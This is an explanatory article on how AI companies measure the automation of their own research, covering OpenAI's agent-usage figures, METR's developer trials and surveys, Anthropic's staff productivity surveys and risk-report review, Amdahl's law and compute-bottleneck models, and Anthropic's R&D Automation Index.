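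At the start of 2026, the median researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the 90th-percentile user was using more than $7,000. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the people in the research organisation worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. More researchers were also running four or more agents at once.

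At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose during 2026, and in August it was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. This measure is closer to research output than running time is, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over the period. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but that doesn't show how many of the extra experiments the agents made possible.

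OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing. Technical help and experiment monitoring also grew notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because attendance had fallen. This is good evidence that agents took over some work that people used to do, leaving the colleagues who had provided that help with time for other work.

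The agents' success rate generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. However, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks where the result was uncertain. If the excluded tasks failed more often than the rest, the true success rate would be lower than the reported one.

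OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its usage figures cover most but not all agents. It says measures such as the amount of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret, and it expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than these measures. It also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

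The same account describes an unplanned test of how research inputs shift between projects. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, to more secure computing environments. Over the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the loss. These numbers imply that Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Someone measuring the input to a single project would have seen a steep fall, even though the laboratory was using almost as much computing power as before.

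### Agent-hours and researcher-hours

The best known of these numbers is 3.1 agent-workdays, which OpenAI repeated in a later business essay, *the work now within reach*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight-hour human workday, added up over agents that work in parallel, including those that other agents start.

If an agent-hour were worth as much as a researcher-hour, OpenAI would have had 4.1 workdays of research labour for each human workday in mid-August, up from less than two before June. Its research workforce would have more than doubled in a few months, which is doubtful for several reasons.

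If OpenAI made its models twice as fast, they could do the same work in half the agent-hours, and AI labour would seem to have fallen. A researcher might start four agents on the same problem and keep only the best answer, which counts as four times the labour for one result. Some agent-hours go into failed attempts or work that a person has to correct. But on well-chosen tasks, an agent-hour may be worth far more than a researcher-hour.

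Agents' share of research inputs is different when measured by cost instead of hours. If OpenAI's two usage figures refer to the same group of people, the top tenth spend at least $7,000 each a day and the next 40% at least $600, so the average is at least $940 per person. If a researcher costs the company $4,000 a day, or about $1 million a year, agents make up at least 19% of the combined cost of people and agents, compared with 76% of the hours.

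Even the 19% depends on how OpenAI values its own computation. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If OpenAI's margin were similar, inference priced at $940 would cost it about $140 to provide, and the agents' share would fall to about 3%. The right price is whatever the company gives up by running the agents. That is very little if it has idle chips, but a company short of chips could have sold the computation to customers, so the market price better reflects what its agents cost.

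Better models also do more work per hour. For people, economists assume that wages capture differences in ability. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the quantity of inference by a quality term that depends on the model's capability. On existing estimates, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more AI labour. At the normal pace of about 13 points a year, a given amount of computation would therefore do as much work as 7 to 49 times that amount did a year earlier. Including this improvement in the illustrative example raises the growth in research input from 3.8x to between 4.6x and 5.6x. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the estimates are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks and generations of models.

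### The data that outsiders want

Chan and colleagues proposed three measures of research inputs in March 2026. The simplest is the number of researchers, broken down by team and seniority. This count would exclude business and legal staff, as well as staff who build products on top of existing models. A falling headcount could be a sign of automation, but a rising one is not evidence against it. Until AI can do every part of the research, people may become more valuable because the parts they still do limit the pace of the whole.

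Another measure is how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, evaluation, internal use of models and service to customers. If internal use grows much faster than customers' use, the company is probably automating more of its research and not just getting bigger. Companies already track their computing power closely, so the main work would be sorting it into these categories. They may be reluctant to publish the results because doing so would reveal a great deal to competitors.

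Chan and colleagues also recommend reporting the capital share, which is spending on research compute divided by all research spending. The capital share is 70% in the illustrative laboratory. It should be easy to calculate from existing accounts, but it combines experimental compute with AI labour. A laboratory that ran larger experiments would have a higher capital share even if it never used an AI agent, so the measure is much more informative when reported alongside the distribution of computing power.

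Cunningham and colleagues ask for similar data in more detail. They want separate counts of researchers and engineers, spending on experimental compute and inference over time, and total research spending, along with a price index that each company would construct itself. They also want to know how much computation went into models released since 2024, because outsiders can't measure algorithmic efficiency well without it. To learn how far one input can replace another, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

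Companies have published some of this:

| Data requested | What was public by late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers by role and seniority | Outside estimates of total staff, growing two- to threefold a year |
| Distribution of computing power | Anthropic's total bill and its cost of serving customers; an outside estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs |
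| Spending on AI labour | OpenAI's median and 90th-percentile use per day; growth in its share of research compute, without the level |
| Total research spending | Anthropic's, in its stock-market filing |
| Capital share | Only partial estimates, such as Tom's Hardware's figure for Anthropic's research compute |

In a note on the paper, two METR researchers who worked on it say that laboratories released a lot of useful data in the preceding six months but could release much more. The most useful addition would be the share of research spending that goes to AI labour. OpenAI's hundredfold increase could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% of its research compute, which would hardly matter, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would change how it does research.

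A laboratory could publish the data needed for the formula without revealing how many chips or researchers it has. It would set each input to 100 in a base year, then report how each index changed and each input's share of spending. Competitors would still learn something about its priorities. But an auditor with access to the accounts could check the figures, and outsiders could calculate how much of any speedup came with more research input.

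## Individual productivity: what researchers report and what they do

A company can measure how much more its human researchers get done because of AI, instead of counting AI as one of the researchers. AI companies mostly estimate this by surveying their staff. In March 2026, the typical Anthropic researcher reported producing about four times as much with the company's newest model as without AI. The reliability of that figure depends on how the question was worded and how well people can judge their own productivity.

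Research has no unit of output like the parts a machinist makes in an hour. One researcher may spend a month showing that an idea doesn't work while another spends it finding a small improvement, and it isn't obvious who got more done. As with patents, the quality of the work often becomes clear only later. Most results also come from several people's work. If one person suggests an experiment, another writes the code and a third spots a flaw in it, each can truthfully say that the project would have failed without them. And once a tool makes some tasks easy, people change what they work on, so comparing their output before and after means comparing different kinds of work.

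### What a survey can ask

Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week writing code for experiments and 20 hours on everything else. AI halves the time she needs for coding, so she finishes her usual work in 30 hours. She uses the other ten to build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken her 200 hours by hand. It's nice to have, but not very important, and is worth about as much to the project as 16 hours of her work before AI. Her uplift depends on what the survey asks:

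| Question | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| How much less time does your old work take? | 40 / 30 | 1.33x |
| How much more valuable is all the work you do now? | (40 + 16) / 40 | 1.4x |
| How much longer would this week's output have taken without AI? | (40 + 200) / 40 | 6x |

METR (2026) calls these uplift on old tasks, uplift in value and uplift on new tasks, and argues that they normally increase in that order. The researcher could have spent her ten spare hours on more of her usual work, which at her new speed would have been worth about 13 hours of the old kind. If she chooses sensibly, the dashboard is worth at least that much. But it must be worth less than 200 hours, or she would have built it before she had AI. Her uplift in value could therefore be anywhere between 1.33x and 6x. Price indexes have the same problem, since estimates of how much better off people are depend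 on whether they use last year's shopping basket or this year's.

METR calls a task like the dashboard a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick. The better AI gets at such tasks, the more the choice of question matters. In METR's example, an engineer divides the day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from an hour to half an hour, uplift is 33% on old tasks and 50% on new ones. If it cuts the time from five hours to one, uplift is 67% on old tasks and 200% on new ones, and uplift in value is 124%.

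The order can also fail to hold, because it assumes that people know how much AI helps them and choose tasks by value. If the researcher built the dashboard for fun, and it was worth only four hours of her old work, her uplift in value would be 1.1x, less than her uplift on old tasks.

People also change what they do within a single kind of task. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimate that Anthropic's chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly use it for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for the tasks they give it by 80%. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, because people tend to bring the chatbot the parts of a task it handles well. For example, someone who translates one paragraph five times as fast with AI won't necessarily translate everything that fast.

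### METR's trials with software developers

In the first half of 2025, METR tested how well developers judge AI's effect on their own speed (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. They expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

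The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in 2026. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date, and the 95% interval for the increase in completion time ran from 2% to 39%. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial at Google in which 96 engineers did a complex task. It found the opposite effect, estimating that AI made them about 21% faster, also with a wide interval. METR (2025) considered the developers' misjudgment a much more robust finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not hold more generally.

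None of this is direct evidence about researchers. A prominent 2024 paper on AI and scientists' productivity doesn't provide any either, because MIT has disowned it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that with AI the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger and that its data had become an unreliable measure of it.

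The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of the rest, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss much of the uplift if developers don't submit the tasks that AI speeds up most. If a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI reduces eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, AI saves 26% of the total time. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial finds a saving of 10%.

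METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Developers who ran agents while doing something else found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

METR is therefore changing its methods. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, and going back to giving everyone a fixed task. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. METR plans to use more surveys as well, despite what its first trial found about them.

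### METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR mainly asked about value, including how many months respondents would have needed without AI to match the value of their last month's work, and how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. It also asked about speed, to see whether the answers differed.

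The median uplift in value was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording, and the median for speed was 3x. This is the order that METR expected, although it was surprised that the gap wasn't bigger. Using the same wording for each date, the median respondent gave these figures for the value of their work:

| Date | Uplift in value |
|---|---|
| March 2025 (from memory) | 1.3x |
| March 2026 | 2x |
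| March 2027 (forecast) | 2.5x |

The 1.3x figure is for March 2025, during METR's first trial, in which AI made experienced developers slower. The survey covered different people doing different work, so 1.3x could still be right for them. But it is also close to the speedup the trial's developers believed they had, so the survey's respondents may be remembering how fast they felt.

Respondents reported more uplift if they used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups. METR's own staff reported the least of any subgroup. METR leans slightly towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates accordingly, but they may also have overcorrected, or may do work that AI helps with less.

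The sample is far from random. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, its staff's contacts and social media, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. People with strong views on AI were probably more likely to answer. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold uplift in value on two or more questions. It could find public examples of work by only two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

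The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak support for the claim that people do twice as much valuable work with AI. People whose productivity doubled might pay a lot for the tools, but most of the value goes to employers, so an employee could be twice as productive and still have little reason to pay.

### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

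For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees. Their estimates of productivity uplift ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x and a mean of 2.52x. Leaving out one answer of 8x would lower the mean to 2.15x.

The Claude Mythos Preview system card reported a geometric mean productivity uplift "on the order of 4×" relative to no AI assistance, but didn't give the number of respondents or the exact question. In June, Anthropic described a March poll of 130 people from its research teams, whose median estimate was also about 4×. Respondents compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

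Taken literally, the question covers only old tasks, which excludes things like the dashboard. But METR suspects that people answer such questions by thinking about the tasks they do now and how long those would take by hand, which gives the highest of the three measures. The 4x is closer to METR's median for speed than to its medians for value. This could be because people misread the question, but Anthropic's researchers also had a better model than most of METR's respondents and may have gained more.

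Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a demanding interpretation of the 4x figure, under which Anthropic would be equally happy if it lost all AI assistance but every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely. It gives a low-confidence guess that AI helped about as much as having staff work 1.55 times as fast, and says that reasonably well-informed Anthropic employees also think the answer is closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

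Much of the disagreement may be about what "productivity" means. Someone who codes four times as fast but spends half the day in meetings could honestly report either a fourfold gain or a smaller overall one. Anthropic could resolve part of the disagreement by asking the same staff all three questions.

### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic also relied on the Opus 4.6 survey in its February 2026 risk report. Most of its automated tests had become too easy, so the 16 employees' answers were its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. From this, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the survey could not support this conclusion.

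METR made two serious criticisms of the survey. First, the lowest probability that respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so their answers would have been the same whether all 16 privately put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%. Second, METR's own trials had made it doubt whether people can accurately report how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that respondents could judge how much more a model they had barely used could do with better tooling.

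Its objections to the sample size and framing were milder. With only 16 people in a random sample, there would be about a one in twenty chance of including nobody who thought the model could replace a colleague, even if 17% of Anthropic's researchers thought so. Respondents were also told that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a stricter safety level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which may have nudged people towards a reassuring answer.

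Five employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged them to clarify, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but pointed out that people might feel less free to give an alarming answer in a conversation, and that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested higher risk. The procedure could therefore correct mistakes in only one direction, even if each conversation was fair.

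Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. In its original review, METR (2026) treated this as a significant error, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the error and to make clear that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements in tooling, so it published an updated review that dropped those two objections but kept the larger ones. METR also argued that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction.

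METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. The conclusion was probably right, though the survey gave little evidence for it. METR recommended using a larger sample and neutral wording, and letting respondents either select a chance below 1% or enter any percentage.

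METR wasn't fully independent in this review. Anthropic supplied confidential material and could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Anthropic's next risk report followed in August. Zvi writes in a commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the trust that can request an outside review had not done so.

Anthropic asked a similar question about Mythos Preview in April and didn't follow up with any respondents. It reported that one of 18 thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on tooling. Those five of 18 are about the same share as the five of 16 who initially didn't answer "unlikely" for Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic considers Mythos Preview much more capable. With samples this small, answers to this question are barely enough to distinguish two generations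 of models.

### Inferring uplift from behaviour

How people spend their time is another source of evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses it to estimate uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person. Others at METR disagree with the modelling and the conclusion.

If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI speeds up nothing else, the simplest version of the model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83x. The exponent is the share of time that used to go to coding. This version assumes that researchers still spend half their time on code, but the result hardly changes if they don't:

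| How easily extra code makes up for less of other work | Coding speedup implied by 8x code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not easily | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Very easily | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers will move their time elsewhere, and code output can rise eightfold only if coding has become extremely fast. If extra code is very useful, they will spend most of their time on coding, and a smaller speedup is enough to produce the same rise. The two effects nearly cancel when output has risen about eightfold. Cunningham (2025) points out that we could tell which case applies if we knew how people divided their time before and after AI. Anthropic could find out by asking its staff.

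The estimate is much more sensitive to how much of their time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable. At 30%, the same formula gives 1.9x, and at 70% it gives 4.3x.

If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's range falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, a rough estimate from METR's first trial, the range falls to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, and including AI's help with tasks other than coding would raise it.

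This approach still depends on people's judgment, even though it doesn't ask them how productive they are, because it assumes that they divide their time in the way that produces the most research. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it wasn't, and people with the same mistaken belief would write too much code with it. Kwa accepts that this could inflate the estimate, as could people using AI to write code because they enjoy it.

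### What self-reports can support

The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting Anthropic's survey figure of 4x for this error gives 2.7x if we divide by that factor, or 3.6x if we subtract the difference of 0.41. The trial doesn't show which correction is better, or whether either applies to different people using much better tools a year later. Researchers who have worked with AI every day for a year may judge its effect more accurately, or they may have forgotten how long tasks took without it.

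Self-reports are more useful for comparisons, because a constant error does not change the ranking. If the same people say that a new model helps them more than the last one, or that AI helps more with code than with choosing experiments, they are probably right. METR's respondents reported more uplift in 2026 than they remembered from 2025. The returning developers in its trials also got better results with newer tools, though this evidence is weak. It is harder for people to tell whether AI helps at all when the effect is small, and the developers in the first trial got it wrong.

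Even a comparison can mislead if the question or the sample changes. Anthropic staff's median estimate of their productivity gain rose from 2x with Opus 4.6 to 4x with Mythos Preview, but the first figure came from 16 people and the second from 130. It is reasonable to conclude that staff found the newer model more helpful, but not that it doubled their productivity.

METR recommends that AI companies define carefully what they want to measure, ask about value instead of speed, and survey managers or people who study productivity, who may be better able to judge how much employees' work has changed. METR also wants to survey its own respondents again. They predicted an uplift of 2.5x for March 2027, and asking them then would show whether their reports match their forecasts.

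## From faster tasks to faster research

A company that knew exactly how much AI helps its researchers would still have to work out how much faster its research is going. In April 2026, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to do this with the 4x figure from Anthropic's staff survey. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood thought it would take only about a third more than the observed uplift. The difference depends largely on how much the research AI doesn't speed up holds back the rest.

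### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 50 go to coding and 50 to everything else. If AI makes coding 8 times as fast, the coding takes 6.25 hours and the whole project takes 56.25, so it goes 1.78 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 50 hours, so faster coding alone could never make it more than twice as fast.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Let the project take one unit of time, and let AI speed up a share p of it by a factor of s. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the faster part now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

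overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with several processors. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

Once coding is 8 times as fast, it takes up 11% of the project's time. Doubling its speed again would raise the overall speedup from 1.78x to 1.88x, whereas making everything else 1.5 times as fast would raise it to 2.53x. Anthropic encountered this problem when Claude began writing most of its code and human review became the constraint. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

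Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In practice, a researcher who can code very quickly might test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which is best. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, people do σ% more of it relative to other work. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When σ stays the same at every price, the formula becomes

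overall speedup = (p × s^(σ−1) + 1 − p)^(1/(σ−1))

With σ at 0, this is Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a researcher who used to spend half the time coding:

| σ | Coding 8x as fast | Coding infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.78x | 2x |
| 0.5 | 2.18x | 4x |
| 1 | 2.83x | no limit |
| 2 | 4.5x | no limit |

The 2.83x is the same as in Kwa's model of Anthropic's staff. Kwa's result hardly depended on σ, but he started from how much more code people wrote. Someone who starts from how much faster people can write code needs to know σ, because it determines how much of the extra speed is useful.

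AI can also learn to do tasks that only people could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a large set of tasks that are complements. In the model, better technology gets more AI research out of each unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The gains from doing the same tasks more efficiently have a ceiling, which rises only when the human-only share falls. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 4x if people have to do half the tasks, 16x if they have to do a quarter and 100x if they have to do a tenth. So an AI model that takes over a few new kinds of research could eventually matter more than one that does the old kinds ten times as fast.

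### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI research also needs computing power for experiments, which a coding model doesn't provide. People disagree about how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. With more labour, a laboratory might design its experiments more carefully, choose better ideas and learn more from small trial runs. But it eventually has to test an idea at a large scale, and more thinking can't replace that test.

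In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for labour and research compute. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If the companies bought far more compute per employee, the two inputs would seem to be substitutes.

In their baseline model, σ is estimated at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Their other model measures compute by the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest AI models, and there the estimate is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ can't be negative in their theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments.

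An invented example shows how the same purchases can lead to such different answers. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of computing power halves, and the largest models grow so much that an experiment near their size needs six times as much computation:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of computation | $1,000 | $500 |
| Computation per experiment | 1 unit | 6 units |
| Price of an experiment | $1,000 | $3,000 |
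| Experiments per researcher | 1 | 1 |
| Computation per researcher | 1 unit | 6 units |

The price of a unit of computation halved and the company bought six times as many units per researcher, so σ is ln 6 / ln 2, or 2.58. But if we measure in experiments instead, σ is zero, because the price of an experiment tripled and the company bought as many per researcher as before. The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve.

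The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They also had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it has.

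The value of σ matters a great deal for runaway acceleration. Whitfill and Wu consider an AI system that can fully replace human researchers at a company whose computing power stays fixed. In the notation of the idea production function, their conditions for explosive growth in algorithms are:

- If labour and compute are substitutes, λ has to be greater than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's weight in research has to be greater than β.
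- If they are complements, β has to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as people discover more of them.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, since it would produce an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' middle estimate of λ/β was 1.4. That is high enough for an explosion if labour and compute are substitutes, but too low if σ is 1 and labour has a weight of 0.55, because the ratio would then have to exceed 1.8.

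The bottleneck could also become less severe if AI systems became much better than people at predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones, because a laboratory would then need fewer large experiments. Whitfill and Wu's model treats this ability as fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring σ more directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, but replacing human labour with AI labour would make it cheaper.

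### Anthropic and Redwood on doubling the pace

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reasoned that uplift on individual tasks does not speed up research by the same factor, partly because promising ideas need testing at scale. It combined the 4x uplift with its own estimates of the elasticity of progress to researcher output and concluded that AI had sped up overall progress by less than 2x. It said that reaching 2x through researchers' productivity would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about 40x. Anthropic didn't publish those elasticity estimates.

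Redwood Research replied that making labour 40 times as fast would yield much more than 2x, and set out its own calculation in two steps:

research progress = (speedup of labour)^0.55 × (growth in experimental compute)^0.45

overall progress = 2/3 × research progress + 1/3

The one third is the share of progress that comes from larger training runs, which AI labour doesn't speed up. With 4x labour and the same experimental compute, research goes about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress requires research to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes about 5.3x labour.

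Redwood is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. The table shows what different assumptions imply. The last two rows are reconstructions of what Anthropic might believe, with values chosen so that a doubling takes about 40x:

| Assumption about labour | Overall progress with 4x labour | Overall progress with 40x labour | Labour speedup needed for 2x |
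|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.7 | 2.1x | 9.1x | 3.7x |
| Exponent 0.55 (Redwood's best guess) | 1.8x | 5.4x | 5.3x |
| Exponent 0.3 | 1.3x | 2.3x | 21x |
| Exponent 0.25 | 1.3x | 2.0x | 39x |
| Starts at 0.55, σ = 5/9 | 1.5x | 2.0x | 37x |

In the last row, labour and computing power are complements, with σ at 5/9. Researchers can move their own time between tasks, as the earlier formula assumes, but they can't turn it into chips. With experimental compute fixed, Whitfill and Wu's equation for research effort gives

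research progress = (0.55 × (speedup of labour)^(−0.8) + 0.45)^(−1.25)

Anthropic's claim would therefore make sense if labour mattered less than half as much as Redwood thinks. It would also make sense if labour mattered just as much at first but computing power soon became a bottleneck. Redwood's formula has a σ of 1, so it puts no ceiling on the speedup, and Redwood trusts the formula only for speedups below about 30x.

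They could also agree about both of these things and still disagree about the 40x, because they may be measuring different kinds of progress. Redwood calculates the pace at the moment labour speeds up and deliberately leaves out diminishing returns. Anthropic's threshold is about the progress made in a whole year, and its system card mentions that returns to research effort diminish over time, so the initial pace would fade during the year. With Redwood's split, algorithms have to make 2.5 years of progress in one year. If efficiency normally triples each year and β is 1, a single jump in labour at the start of the year has to be 37x to achieve this. With β at 0.5 it has to be 13x, and with β at 0.2, as for computer chips, 7x. (New models arriving during the year would give labour further boosts, so the initial jump could be smaller.)

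Redwood also applies the 4x to everything researchers do. If it covers only five-sixths of their work, and the rest goes no faster, then by Amdahl's law the overall labour speedup is 2.7x. Anthropic's 40x on the same tasks would be an overall speedup of 5.3x in Redwood's sense. Redwood allows for something like this, and says that Anthropic's statement would be reasonable if it meant only that progress might double when this loosely defined survey answer reached 40x.

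The share of progress that comes from algorithms also matters. Anthropic's policy gives an illustration in which algorithms and computing power contribute equally, so research has to go three times as fast to double overall progress. With an exponent of 0.55, labour then has to be 7.4 times as fast instead of 5.3. Redwood says that the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give a figure of around 8x.

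Despite all this, in April the two organisations roughly agreed on how fast overall progress was. Applying either of the reconstructed conversions to Anthropic's 4x gives overall progress of 1.3x to 1.5x. Redwood's own guess of the uplift was smaller, at 1.55x, but its conversion assumes that a given uplift speeds up overall progress more, so the result is 1.2x.

Redwood and Anthropic would disagree more about what to expect next. Under Redwood's conversion, a true uplift of five or six times would double the pace of progress, while under Anthropic's, uplift could keep growing for much longer before the company had to act. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's autumn review found Anthropic's capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier pace, with an interval of roughly 1.3x to 3x. If AI caused most of this, Redwood's conversion looks closer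 to the truth, because the 5x uplift it implies is easier to believe than the 40x implied by Anthropic's. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing its elasticity, or by letting outsiders review it in private, as Redwood suggested.

### How much of the research does Claude lead?

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published another kind of measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It rates the company's AI research and development on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

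Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured. To reach AL5, it would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

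Anthropic had its own models make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and that there is no standard method for such measurements. A model might give AI too much credit when the records don't show how much a person contributed. The index could also rise without any change in the work if Anthropic used a different model for each reading. To check for these problems, Anthropic could have people rate a sample of the same records and have the newest model rate February's records again. The company plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor its key metrics.

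Even a perfectly accurate share would not give a pace. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks that each used to take an hour, and AI now leads 26 of them:

| What else is true | Human hours needed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI takes as long as doing the task | 100 | 1x |
| Supervising takes half as long | 87 | 1.15x |
| Supervising takes no time | 74 | 1.35x |
| Supervising takes half as long, and AI makes the other 74 tasks 1.5x as fast | 62 | 1.6x |

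The index is 26% in every row. It rises when a task moves from "collaborates" to "leads", even if the person in charge spends just as long on it, but not when a better model speeds up tasks that people still direct closely.

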